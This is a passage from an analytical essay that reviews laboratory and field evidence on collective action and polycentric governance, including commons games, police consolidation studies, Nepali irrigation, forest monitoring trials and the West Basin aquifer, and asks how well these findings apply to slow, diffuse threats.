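After ten rounds of this, the experimenters let some groups talk face to face before each decision. Decisions stayed private, and the players learned only the group's total, so nobody could tell who had broken a promise. The groups agreed on a plan and often kept to it, and their earnings rose substantially, although in theory the talk should have changed nothing. When the total came out too high, they scolded the unknown offender.

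Other groups couldn't talk, but their players could pay a fee to fine another player. They did so often, though purely self-interested players never would, since the punisher pays the whole fee and most of the benefit goes to others. Overuse fell, but the groups lost more in fees and fines than they gained from the improvement. A few fines went to players who had limited their own use, apparently in revenge.

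Groups did best when they could talk and then decide whether to set up their own system of fines. Those that set one up earned 90% of the maximum, even after Ostrom subtracted the fines. They needed few fines because few players broke the agreement.

Groups that voted for fines may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the fines may not fully explain the results. Still, the experiments are good evidence against the view that only an outside enforcer can make people keep their promises. They are weaker evidence for polycentric governance, because eight people who agree on one set of rules and one system of fines are in effect a single center.

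### An outside rule against three minutes of talk

Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, compared letting people talk to each other with imposing a rule from outside. In three rural areas of Colombia, 112 villagers took part in 14 groups of eight. Each villager decided how many months a year, up to eight, to spend gathering firewood, knowing that gathering eroded the soil and spoiled everyone's drinking water. Many of them faced a similar choice in real life. They would all have earned the most if each had gathered for one month. If all were purely self-interested, each would gather for six months and earn only about 24% as much.

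With neither talk nor a rule, the villagers averaged about 4.4 months of gathering. After at least eight rounds, the experimenters let nine of the groups talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five groups still couldn't talk, but faced a new limit of one month. In each round, a player had a 1-in-16 chance of being inspected and fined 100 points for every month over the limit. Standard theory predicted that this rule would lower gathering from six months to five and raise earnings by 73%.

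At first the rule worked better than predicted, and average gathering fell below two months. Then players noticed that inspections were rare and that others were breaking the rule. By the last three rounds the average was back to 4.1 months, and each player earned 366 points a round, down from 403 just before the rule began. The talking groups reduced their gathering by less, from 4.4 months to 3.5, but the improvement lasted, and their earnings rose from 370 points a round to 471.

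Cardenas and colleagues concluded that the outside rule had crowded out people's concern for one another. Before the rule, players spent about three and a half fewer months gathering than would have earned them the most, given what the others were doing. By the end, the difference was less than two months.

This conclusion rests on five groups, one of which behaved differently from the rest. Its members earned 641 points a round at the end, close to the maximum, while the other four groups averaged 296. Over all the rounds with the rule, the five groups earned 449 points, only slightly less than the groups that talked.

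Enforcement was also very weak. Under the experiment's payoff formula, a player who gathered for two months while everyone else obeyed the rule would gain about 43 points, while the average fine was 6.25. Inspections would have had to be about seven times as frequent for obedience to earn more points. The experimenters chose weak enforcement because villagers like these usually encounter it in real life. The result therefore shows the risk of issuing rules that an authority can't enforce, but it doesn't show how a single owner with real power would do. No group both talked and had a rule, although Cardenas and colleagues suspected that a rule made with local people would do better.

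### Saving up to prevent a disaster

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced a game that more closely resembles a slow catastrophe. Students played in groups of six. Each received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account in each of ten rounds. If the group's total reached €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they risked losing everything. Ten groups played at each of three risk levels: 90%, 50% and 10%. Five groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one did at 50%, and none did at 10%.

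A player who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps an average of €4 at a risk of 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. In purely financial terms, the groups that faced a 10% risk were therefore right not to meet the target. At 90%, players would keep five times as much by succeeding as by paying nothing, but half the groups still narrowly missed the target.

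Delay makes cooperation harder. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a version of the game in which players cooperated less when the reward for success came several weeks later, and even less when the benefit went to future generations. In a creeping crisis, the people who pay for prevention may never benefit from it.

Some arrangements without an authority did help, and Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) reviewed two of them in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. In a study by Milinski's team, an interim target halfway through the game slightly improved a group's chances of reaching the final target. In a study by Tavoni and colleagues, software made three players pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing, which left the second three richer. When players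 then chose for themselves, the richer ones still paid much less than the poorer ones. Success became much more likely when players could announce how much they meant to give, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference and the poor were willing to believe them.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The players in these games knew exactly how much was enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied what happens when players don't know this. They put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 apiece and ten more at €1 apiece. Every chip earned each group member €0.05, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

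When players knew the threshold, eight of ten groups reached it. The other two failed because one player in each gave far less than promised, and one player's shortfall is enough to make a weakest-link task fail. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, since all ten groups succeeded when the loss could be anywhere between €10 and €20.

Every group suffered the loss when the threshold was uncertain. When it could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups bought an average of only 77. One group had a 7% chance of escaping the loss, and the other nine had none. When the loss was uncertain too, three of the ten groups had a chance of escaping it, at best 20%.

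An uncertain threshold weakens each player's incentive to contribute. If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and nine players have bought 135, the tenth can avoid losing €15 by buying the last 15 chips, which cost €6 in all. Nobody has a reason to drop out as long as the rest do their part, so the players are in an assurance game. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05, but the chip costs €1. It's worth €2 to the ten players together, so they would all gain if everyone kept buying, but each does better to stop, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

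Uncertainty also made promises unreliable. When the threshold was known, 98% of players gave at least what they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, 82% gave less, although the average pledge was slightly higher. Fuller discussion might have prevented some of the collapse. In the earlier experiment, which found that talk helps even in a prisoner's dilemma, players met face to face and could talk again after each round, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's students exchanged numbers by computer before a single decision.

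Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied the width of the range in a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Their theory predicted that cooperation could survive only if the range was narrower than about 15.8 chips, because only then is an extra chip worth more to its buyer than the €1 it costs.

| Where the threshold lay | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to escape the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
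|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results changed roughly where the theory predicted. In the narrowest range, each of the six groups that weren't certain to escape still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. The results for the known threshold and the widest range exactly match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same groups, which would leave only the middle three rows as new evidence.

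In real life, a warning usually arrives after people have been uncertain for a long time. Hurlstone and colleagues imitated this with 240 people in groups of six, using a version of Milinski's game in which players who missed the threshold lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to either $84–$156 or $108–$132.

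The average chance of escaping the loss was 90% when players knew the threshold and 42% when they stayed uncertain. It was 38% after the vaguer warning and 61% after the more precise one. Contributions clearly rose after the precise warning, but with only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 61% and 42% could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning reached $132, or $22 a player, the amount that guaranteed they would escape the loss.

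Uncertainty was less destructive here than it was for Barrett and Dannenberg's students. The range started at zero, so every dollar saved lowered the risk, and a group that saved $101 had a 42% chance of having saved enough. In the earlier experiments, the first hundred chips did nothing to prevent the disaster. Uncertainty may therefore do less damage when partial efforts bring partial protection.

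These results link noticing a threat to holding back from what causes it. Watchers who pool their measurements could, in principle, turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game by locating the threshold more exactly. But they would need to narrow a range of 100 chips to 15.8, which means cutting the uncertainty by a factor of about 6.3. If that uncertainty came from independent errors, like those of the five agencies in the earlier example, they would have to average about 40 equally good estimates. Barrett and Dannenberg warned that early signals of a climate tipping point may be wrong or come too late, and thought countries needed some way of enforcing restraint, such as trade restrictions.

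A threat with no agreed measure is even harder to address. Climate scientists know what to measure, but nobody has a way to measure how close a society is to losing control of its institutions.

### Several groups at once

Most of these experiments put everyone in one group. There is much less evidence about many groups that affect each other, as in polycentric governance. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided 18 players into six "countries" of three, which together had to reach a target. Game theorists call a strategy extortionate if it makes cooperation worthwhile for the others but gives its user a larger share of the benefit. If such strategies do well between countries, a group of countries can still avert a disaster, but the fair-minded ones will contribute more than their share.

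Linked groups may also react differently to uncertainty. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) reviews experiments in which a shock such as extreme weather could suddenly change how much a resource produced. Such shocks reduced cooperation in every experiment except one, in which two groups interacted. One exception isn't enough to support a theory, but local funds can also draw money away from global ones, so results from a single group of eight may be a poor guide to a world of many groups.

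### Smoke and street fights

Someone has to recognize a threat before people can cooperate against it. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a waiting room and let smoke drift in through a vent. Students who were alone usually reported the smoke, but those in small groups often stayed where they were. A group was less likely to report it at all than a student who was alone.

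The volunteer's dilemma doesn't explain this very well, because reporting smoke takes almost no effort and the students were in the room with it. Latané and Darley proposed that each student saw the others sitting calmly and concluded that there was no danger, while the others were doing the same. Watchers who take their cue from one another aren't independent, however many there are. Agencies could make the same mistake if each one treats the others' silence as evidence that all is well. They could partly avoid it by recording their own judgments before hearing anyone else's.

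Bystanders' behavior in real public conflicts is more encouraging than in the laboratory. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) examined surveillance footage of 219 such conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander did something to help in nine out of ten conflicts, and help was more likely when more bystanders were present.

This is compatible with the older finding that each person is less likely to help when others are present. Suppose a person alone would step in half the time, and each of ten people would do so only a fifth of the time. If the ten decide independently, the chance that at least one steps in is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so a victim is better off with ten hesitant bystanders than with one. But in the smoke experiment, the chance that anyone in a group acted was lower than for a person alone, so hesitation can outweigh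 the advantage of numbers.

PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* lists limitations that the researchers noted. They counted even a calming touch as an intervention, many of the conflicts were near bars and nightclubs where bystanders may have been drinking, and footage can't establish what caused people to step in. A calming touch may be enough in a quarrel, but a regulator's equivalent, such as a letter of concern, might achieve little.

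The most important difference may be that a fight is unmistakable. Bystanders can see that something is wrong and that others see it too, whereas smoke from a vent might be steam or a fault in the heating. A creeping crisis is more like the smoke, at least in its early years, so the street footage is better evidence of how groups of bystanders respond to an obvious emergency than of how they notice a slow one.

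### From players to agencies and firms

The use of students as subjects may not matter much, although they are an unusual group. According to Ostrom, more than 200 forest users in rural Colombia played a similar game, with and without being allowed to talk, and behaved broadly as university students had. It is harder to apply the results to officials and managers, because students and villagers decide for themselves and keep their own winnings. An official or manager acts for an organization, may have to answer to voters or shareholders, and may leave before a promise has to be kept.

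Some results should hold up under this change better than others. Talk among eight people in a room probably works partly because breaking a promise to someone's face is embarrassing, and a company may not face that pressure. The collapse under an uncertain threshold should hold up better because it follows from self-interest. The theory predicted that self-interested players would buy no chips, but the students bought 77 per group, so a firm that calculates more carefully might contribute less than they did. Environment for Development's *Climate negotiations relying on "dangerous" thresholds will not succeed* quotes Barrett and Dannenberg's view that real negotiations are more complex than their game but have the same basic incentive problem.

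The experimenter acts as an authority in every laboratory, counting the tokens honestly, collecting the fines and making sure that nobody hides a contribution or leaves with the money. Players who set up their own punishments rely on this service without having to build or pay for it. Agencies and firms would need auditors, courts or some other trusted record-keeper to do the same work. The experiments therefore give more support to self-government under reliable common rules, which is close to what polycentric theory proposes, than to self-government with no higher authority.

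Finally, a two-hour game can miss slow changes. In the Colombian experiment, players earned 537 points a round in the first three rounds under the outside rule and 366 in the last three. If the experimenters had stopped after three rounds of the rule, they would have concluded that it was a great success.

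## Police, irrigation and forests: measured comparisons in the field

In the late 1960s and the 1970s, several national bodies urged American metropolitan areas to merge their police departments. Some proposals would have cut the number of agencies by as much as 90%, and others would have set a minimum of between 10 and 50 officers per department. The reformers believed that small departments duplicated each other's work, could not afford specialists and lost suspects who crossed a city boundary. Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker (1976) noted in *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* that none of the major recommendations cited any evidence.

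Their group at Indiana University set out to collect field evidence. Field studies can observe real officials doing their usual jobs, which laboratory games cannot. But researchers can rarely choose which town gets which form of government, so they have to compare places that are otherwise similar.

### Neighborhoods alike in everything but their police

From 1970 the group compared neighborhoods that had similar incomes, housing and racial makeup but police departments of different sizes. Comparing a big city with its suburbs would have revealed little about policing, because the suburbs are usually richer and have less crime. *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) brought the results together.

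The first study took place in and around Indianapolis. Three small cities, each with 12,000 to 16,000 residents and 18 to 25 officers, bordered the area served by the Indianapolis police, who had more than 1,100 officers for nearly 500,000 people. Next to each small city, the researchers chose a matching neighborhood inside Indianapolis. All six areas were white and middle-class, with single-family homes. Interviewers asked residents whether they had been victims of crime, how the police had responded and what they thought of the service.

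The large department did no better than any of the small ones on any measure. The residents it served were victims of crime more often, received help less often and waited longer for it. They were also less likely to call their police outstanding.

However, the small cities spent $12.76 per resident on policing, while the researchers estimated that Indianapolis spent $10.72 in the matched neighborhoods, about half its citywide average. The small cities therefore got better service for 19% more money, and Whitaker and colleagues did not claim that these cities were more efficient.

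Small departments also did better in similar studies in Grand Rapids and Nashville, and in Grand Rapids they spent less. Police stopped residents about equally often in each matched set of neighborhoods, which is evidence against the suspicion that small-town police win approval by being lenient with local people.

In *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness* (1974), Ostrom and Whitaker compared two poor Black villages outside Chicago with three similar neighborhoods in the city. Each village spent about $40,000 a year on its police. Part-time officers earned $1.60 an hour, and one lieutenant usually patrolled in his own car, with a radio he had paid for himself. Chicago spent more than 14 times as much on policing each neighborhood. Yet villagers reported experiences with the police similar to those of the city residents on four of seven measures and better ones on the other three.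 They also rated their police about the same as the city residents did on four of eight questions and higher on the rest.

The villages' budgets leave out part of the cost of their policing, because they relied on the county sheriff for investigations and laboratory work. They also had trouble keeping good officers, who tended to leave for better-paid departments once they had some experience. The villages could patrol cheaply partly because the much larger sheriff's department did the specialized work, so the study is better evidence for a mixed system than for small departments on their own.

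The 1972 St. Louis study was larger, and its results were less clear-cut. It covered 44 neighborhoods, and the researchers counted how many in each group did better than the overall average.

| Neighborhoods that did better than average on each measure | 10 officers or fewer | 11 to 76 officers | 436 or 2,200 officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who had been victims of crime | 78% | 42% | 45% |
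| Residents the police had assisted | 33% | 67% | 36% |
| Residents who knew someone the police had mistreated | 44% | 46% | 63% |
| Residents who said police responded very rapidly | 33% | 79% | 9% |
| Residents who called the police outstanding | 44% | 67% | 9% |
| Residents who strongly agreed that police treated all equally | 78% | 46% | 45% |

Medium-sized departments did best on speed and overall approval, while the smallest did best on victimization and equal treatment. Large departments did best on one measure: fewer of their residents knew anyone the police had mistreated. Ostrom said in her Nobel lecture that the group had never found a large centralized department that outperformed smaller ones in similar neighborhoods on multiple indicators, which is consistent with the large departments' lead on a single one.

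The number of large departments was also small. Only two, those of the city and county of St. Louis, served the 11 neighborhoods in the right-hand column. Across all five metropolitan areas, the studies compared about six large departments with their smaller neighbors. If a few of the six were badly run for reasons unrelated to size, the pattern could be much weaker elsewhere.

### Eighty metropolitan areas

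The comparisons of matched neighborhoods tested whether small departments could do their job, but not whether dozens of departments in one area would coordinate or get in each other's way. To find out, the group surveyed the police in 80 metropolitan areas. Each area had fewer than 1.5 million people and lay within a single state, so the study left out the largest, such as New York.

Ostrom and colleagues counted 1,454 agencies that patrolled, controlled traffic or investigated crimes, but found very little duplication. Where two agencies covered the same area, they usually took turns. A small town's officers might patrol from 8 a.m. to midnight and leave the rest of the night to the county sheriff. State police kept to the freeways, which local police rarely patrolled. Detectives from different agencies coordinated their investigations. About nine in ten patrol agencies gave or received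 emergency help outside their own territory, although only about half belonged to a formal mutual aid agreement. Boundaries also mattered less than reformers had thought, since at least 30 states let officers chase suspects statewide in some or all circumstances.

These areas were polycentric rather than fragmented by Vincent Ostrom's test, because the agencies took each other into account. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues added that finding a system did not mean it was working as well as it could.

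The agencies also divided their work by type. Only 83 crime laboratories served the 80 areas. Just 8% of the agencies did their own laboratory analysis, and 15% trained their own recruits. Ostrom reported in her Nobel lecture that areas with many independent producers were more efficient at providing direct services to citizens, such as patrol, while areas with few producers were more efficient at radio communication and laboratory analysis.

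People who cite the police studies in support of polycentric governance tend to leave out radios and laboratories, which differ from patrol because towns can save money by sharing them. Suppose a laboratory costs $1 million a year and can handle 10,000 samples. Ten towns with 500 samples each would pay $2,000 per sample if each had its own laboratory, and $200 if they shared one. Sharing patrol officers brings no such saving, because an officer can be in only one place at a time. In *Organizational economics* (2010), a comment on an article by the judge and economist Richard Posner, Ostrom complained that many policy proposals lump every type of police service together. The same complaint applies to arguments about threats. Watching for signs of trouble is more like patrol, while testing samples or maintaining a common database is more like running a laboratory, and one shared facility may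 serve many independent watchers better than each having its own.

### Doubts about the police evidence

Whitaker and colleagues measured police work by surveying residents because official crime figures were worse. Departments record crimes differently, and they may change how they record them when they are judged by the figures. But people's satisfaction also depends on their expectations, and the political scientist Brian Stipak warned in 1979 that it may not reflect the quality of a service at all. Some of the Indiana measures avoid this problem, since people generally know whether a burglar has broken into their house, but ratings of the police are more vulnerable to it. Roger Parks replied in *Linking Objective and Subjective Measures of Performance* (1984) that what police did affected what citizens noticed, which in turn affected how they rated the service.

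In *Governmental Fragmentation Versus Consolidation*, Lyons and Lowery (1989) used the group's method, comparing matched neighborhoods in two Kentucky areas, and got a different answer. Lexington had merged its city and county governments, while the area around Louisville still had many governments. Residents of the Louisville area were no more satisfied with their services, and no better informed about them, than residents of Lexington. The study covered local services in general, so it doesn't directly contradict the police results, but it weakens the idea that small governments please their residents wherever they exist.

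The survey of 80 areas measured how departments deployed their officers but did not measure how safe people were. At 10 p.m., departments with 5 to 10 officers typically had one officer on the street for fewer than 2,400 residents, while those with more than 150 had one for more than 4,200. In *Policing Metropolitan America* (1977), Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker warned against concluding from this that small departments protected people better, because nobody had yet shown what additional patrols achieved. In an experiment in Kansas City in the early 1970s, police had stopped routine patrols in some areas and at least doubled them in others, with no clear effect on crime or on people's fear of it.

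Parks (1982), in *Metropolitan Service Delivery Structure and Police Performance*, tried to measure efficiency without surveys. He divided the number of crimes each department cleared by arrest, and the number of patrol units it put on the street, by the department's resources. He plotted the departments on a graph and drew a curve through the best ones. A department on the curve got as much from its resources as any other, and one halfway between the origin and the curve got half as much.

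Parks drew separate curves for areas with few and with many police agencies, and the curve for areas with many agencies lay further out. He suggested that police chiefs, officials and voters with many neighbors to watch had more chances to learn what worked. Elinor Ostrom expected this kind of mutual learning in polycentric systems. But Parks called the results preliminary, and he hadn't yet adjusted for other differences between the areas.

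The best department in an area with many agencies will also tend to look better than the best in an area with few, even if only luck separates the departments. When scores vary at random, the best of 5 will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 about 2.2. This may explain some of the gap between the curves. Comparing average departments would have been a fairer test.

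### Farmers' canals and government canals

For natural resources, Ostrom's group relied instead on existing case studies. Anthropologists, engineers and historians had described hundreds of fisheries and irrigation systems, each using the terms of their own field. The group screened more than 500 of these studies, kept the few that recorded who the users were, what rules they followed and what state the resource was in, and coded them in the same way.

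Tang (1989), in *Institutions and Collective Action in Irrigation Systems*, explained that farmers who share a canal face two collective action problems, which are investing together in its upkeep and dividing the water. Farmers near the source can take what they want before the water reaches anyone else.

Tang's set of cases contained 47 irrigation systems. According to Ostrom's lecture, 18 of the 25 farmer-managed systems (72%) performed well. For the 12 government-managed systems, the lecture gives "only 40 percent (n = 7)," which can't be right, because 7 of 12 is 58%. Possibly 7 is the number that performed badly, since 5 of 12 would be 42%.

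The farmers did better either way, but the uncertainty matters because the groups are so small. If farmers and governments were equally good at running canals, a gap this large in the farmers' favor would arise by chance about 8% of the time with 5 successful government systems, and about 32% of the time with 7. The cases were also not a random sample. Scholars like to write about communities that have kept a canal going for centuries, and they can't interview the people who ran a system that collapsed long ago.

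Nepal offered a better test because it had many systems of both kinds. Wai Fung Lam, who worked with Ostrom, compared about 150 of them in *Governing Irrigation Systems in Nepal* (1998). He looked at the condition of the canals, how much water reached the fields and how much the fields produced. Farmer-governed systems did better on average on all three measures, and the pattern held when the group later extended the data to 229 systems.

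This is much stronger evidence than the 47 cases, and the result is surprising because the government systems often had better engineering. But government systems also tended to be larger, and larger canals have more users who don't know each other. Governments may also take on the sites that farmers found too difficult. Lam adjusted statistically for some of these differences, but no one assigned canals to farmers or officials at random.

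In *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* (1993), Ostrom and the economist Roy Gardner explained how a better-built dam could leave some farmers worse off. Many farmer-built systems in Nepal divert the river with dams of stones, brushwood and mud, which floods wash away every year. Farmers near the source can't rebuild the dam without help from those further down, who can demand a fair share of the water in return. If an aid agency replaces it with a permanent concrete dam, the farmers upstream no longer need that help, and those further down may lose their bargaining power and some of their water.

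### Forests inside and outside parks

The International Forestry Resources and Institutions program, which Ostrom founded in the 1990s, sent teams to measure forests in many countries and interview the people who used them. Tanya Hayes used its data in *Parks, People, and Forest Protection* (2006) to compare 163 forests. Governments had legally protected 76 of them, and the other 87 were public, private or communal land with various uses. Foresters who had surveyed each site rated the density of its vegetation. Hayes found no statistically significant difference between the protected forests and the rest.

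Hayes's comparison rules out a large, general advantage for official parks in this sample, where having a legal owner on paper was not enough to make a visible difference. But it doesn't show that protection has no effect. Governments may have put parks where forests were already in trouble, or in remote places that nobody was threatening, and the ratings were taken only once, on a five-point scale.

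In *Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (2005), Gibson, Williams and Ostrom studied 178 groups of forest users and found that forests tended to be in better condition where the users regularly monitored compliance with the rules. The association held regardless of whether the group was formally organized, how heavily its members depended on the forest, and how much they trusted and cooperated with one another. Part of the association could run the other way, since users have more reason to guard a rich forest than a ruined one. Establishing that monitoring improves a resource would take an experiment.

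### Eight principles and how they have held up

Ostrom had hoped to find the particular rules that made communities succeed. There turned out to be far too many. Her group recorded 27 different kinds of rules about who could use a resource and 112 about how, when and where they could use it, and no particular rule worked everywhere. She gave up on specific rules and looked for broader features that long-lived systems shared and failed ones lacked. In 1990 she published eight "design principles." Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later refined the wording, and she adopted their changes:

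1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who gain more bear more of the cost.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors watch both the users and the resource, and they are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. People can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
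7. The government recognizes the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, governance has several nested layers.

Cox and colleagues also checked the principles against other researchers' studies. Ostrom reported that they had analyzed over 100, and that two-thirds confirmed that robust systems had most of the principles and failed ones did not. The version they published in 2010 covered 91 studies and reached the same favorable conclusion. Ostrom thought some of the critics had read the principles too rigidly.

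Two-thirds is a respectable result for a theory tested on cases it was not built from. It would be more impressive if terms such as "clear boundaries" and "low cost" left less room for judgment. A researcher who knows that a fishery collapsed may find it easy to decide that its boundaries weren't clear. The principles also don't specify how many of the eight are needed, or which.

*Explaining success and failure in the commons* (2016), by Jacopo Baggio and colleagues, compared combinations of principles in 69 cases of irrigation, fishing and forestry. Rules that suited local conditions, with contributions in proportion to benefits, were important for all three. The value of the other principles depended on the resource. Clear boundaries around the group of users mattered more for mobile resources such as tuna, and monitoring mattered more for stationary ones such as forests. Since the right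 combination changes even between a fishery and a forest, the list can't be used as a recipe for a new sort of problem.

### Six trials of community monitoring

The principles describe what successful communities have in common, but they don't show whether introducing one of them would help a community that lacks it. Tara Slough and colleagues tested this for monitoring in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (2021), using coordinated randomized trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. Three of the trials dealt with water and three with forests. Local partners helped 400 randomly chosen communities set up regular monitoring of their resource, and the researchers collected the same data in 347 communities without the program.

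Most of the 400 communities adopted regular monitoring over a year. When the researchers combined the six trials, they found that people in those communities used less of the resource, were more satisfied with how it was managed and knew more about its condition, though all these effects were modest.

In the Peruvian trial, satellites detected possible clearings in the forests of Indigenous communities in the Amazon, and trained, paid residents went out to check them. In the first year, communities with the program lost roughly half as much tree cover as those without it. In the second year, the researchers could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. The effect of the outside rule in the Colombian firewood game had faded in a similar way. Two years is still a short time, given that some of the canals and pastures that inspired the design principles have lasted for centuries.

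These trials are the best causal evidence in the field because they assigned communities to the program at random. They tested only one of Ostrom's eight principles, monitoring, and only when outsiders introduced it. The results suggest that a government or charity can start monitoring that works. Ostrom's cases left this in doubt because most of those communities had developed their own arrangements, and monitoring might have worked only where people were cooperative enough to invent it. The trials also suggest that the benefit will be much smaller than comparisons of thriving and ruined commons imply.

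### Self-government is not the same as many centers

Most of these comparisons test whether people close to a problem can manage it themselves. A village with one water committee is self-governing, but it has a single center, like the groups of eight in the laboratory. Six of the eight principles mainly concern what happens inside one group, and only the last two mainly concern its relations with other authorities. The results from Nepal therefore count against distant owners, but not against having a single owner.

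There is less evidence about overlapping centers, and almost all of it comes from studies of police. It shows that many agencies can divide up work, help each other in emergencies and share laboratories without anyone in charge of them all. It is less certain whether many agencies perform better than a few. Ostrom and Parks reanalyzed a national survey from the 1960s and found that, contrary to reformers' predictions, areas with more agencies per 100,000 people did not have worse or costlier service. But when they used the total number of agencies in an area, they found some support for the reformers, especially on cost.

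Overlap can also do harm. Many American departments later adopted community policing, which drew support from the Indiana studies. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) describes the results as generally ineffective and often unsustainable, and attributes this to strategic interaction among federal, state and local agencies. If that is right, small departments lost some of their advantages when larger agencies became involved in their work. This is a problem for a theory that relies on larger units to support smaller ones.

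### From canals to diffuse threats

In irrigation and policing, the people who suffer from bad management can see it, and they can also complain, vote or refuse to work. A farmer with a dry field knows something is wrong and can often walk up the canal and find the open gate. Someone who calls the police knows whether they came. None of this is true of antibiotic resistance, where a patient may die of a resistant infection years after doctors in another country overprescribed.

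Stable membership matters as much. Small fines work among farmers who share a canal because an offender will still be there next season and wants to keep a good name. A company in a new industry may merge, move abroad or go bankrupt before its neighbors have learned to trust it. The first design principle is clear boundaries around the users and the resource, which a diffuse threat lacks more or less by definition. The evidence for local self-government therefore applies poorly to such threats, except where they can be divided into local parts, such as infections within one hospital.

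Monitoring probably carries over best. The trials did not require communities to have invented their own systems, and in Peru satellites did some of the monitoring. Monitors would still need something they can measure, as they had with trees, and would have to answer to people who would suffer if they kept quiet.

Farmers at the far end of a canal got their water because the others needed their labor. A useful improvement such as a concrete dam could remove that need, and with it their water, without anyone intending it. Kulveit and colleagues fear the same effect on a much larger scale if AI makes people's work unnecessary. Self-government in Nepal worked partly because each group needed the others, so it is doubtful evidence about a future in which that is no longer true.

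The police findings on overlapping agencies are easier to apply elsewhere, because mutual aid and shared laboratories don't depend on a bounded resource. Separate health agencies or regulators could copy both. But every department gained from these agreements, and none had to give up something its own residents wanted. The matched-neighborhood studies also didn't measure whether a well-policed suburb pushed its burglars into the next town. Reformers had cited such spillovers as a reason to merge departments, and nearly all the harm from a diffuse threat spills over in this way.

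## Case studies of polycentric systems over decades

Slow threats develop over decades, but most studies of polycentric governance cover two years or less. Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, reviewed the field up to 2020. They collected 302 articles, mostly by searching a large journal index for the term "polycentric governance." Of these, 179 were peer-reviewed empirical studies, and 112 examined polycentric governance itself rather than mentioning it only as background or a recommendation.

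About half of the studies assessed how well the arrangements worked. Many reported good results, especially in managing natural resources, while others found the arrangements ineffective or harmful.

| Claim about polycentric governance | Studies that supported it | Evidence that qualifies it |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves room to experiment and learn | Nearly a dozen | At least five said this doesn't happen automatically |
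| It lets people fit rules to local conditions | At least three | Outsiders' reforms sometimes weakened local users' authority |
| It copes well with shocks | Several | Only where the bodies could coordinate |
| It makes coordination costly | At least a dozen | Costs may fall as participants get to know each other |
| It weakens accountability | At least eight | Much depends on how new bodies fit in with old ones |
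| It excludes marginalized groups | At least seven | |
| Powerful actors can manipulate it | At least four | At least two suggested that it can prevent this |

These counts don't reliably show which findings are better supported, because researchers picked cases that interested them, single case studies were most common, and only 33 studies stated a hypothesis or proposition. Baldwin and colleagues first tried to compare the studies systematically but gave up because many papers did not make clear what they were explaining or what the proposed explanation was.

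One pattern does fit the theory, which is that divided authority adapted well to environmental change where the bodies involved had good ways to coordinate and share information, and badly where they didn't. But no study directly tested whether successful adjustments accumulate over the long term and give people more options, which is the claim that matters most for a creeping crisis. The few cases that researchers have followed for decades are therefore worth a closer look, starting with the one Elinor Ostrom studied first.

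### Salt water in the West Basin

West Basin is an aquifer beside the Pacific in Los Angeles County. In 1945 the local water industry consisted of about 310 enterprises, including oil companies, cities, private water companies and farmers. Those that pumped from the aquifer were taking out fresh water faster than nature replaced it, and sea water was seeping in. Like Hardin's herders, each pumper had a reason to carry on. Elinor Ostrom described what happened next in her doctoral dissertation, *Public Entrepreneurship* (1965).

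Two public agencies noticed the danger early. In 1934, the state's Division of Water Resources warned that salt water might enter the basin, but inferred that a layer of clay gave some protection. In the early 1940s, the county's Flood Control District found rising salt levels in wells at Manhattan Beach, and its chief engineer warned the pumpers in several letters. Neither agency had authority to do more than investigate and report. The state published a more alarming report in 1944, and the next year the major pumpers formed an association to discuss the problem. The agencies did reasonably well at noticing the threat, a best-shot task, but 11 years passed between the first warning and any organized response.

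The pumpers then needed facts they all accepted. In October 1945 two water companies and a city sued the other known pumpers, and the court asked the state's Department of Public Works to act as a neutral referee and establish the physical facts of the basin, which took six years. In 1952 the pumpers were taking 90,000 acre-feet a year, and the referee recommended limiting pumping to a "safe yield" of 30,000. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.)

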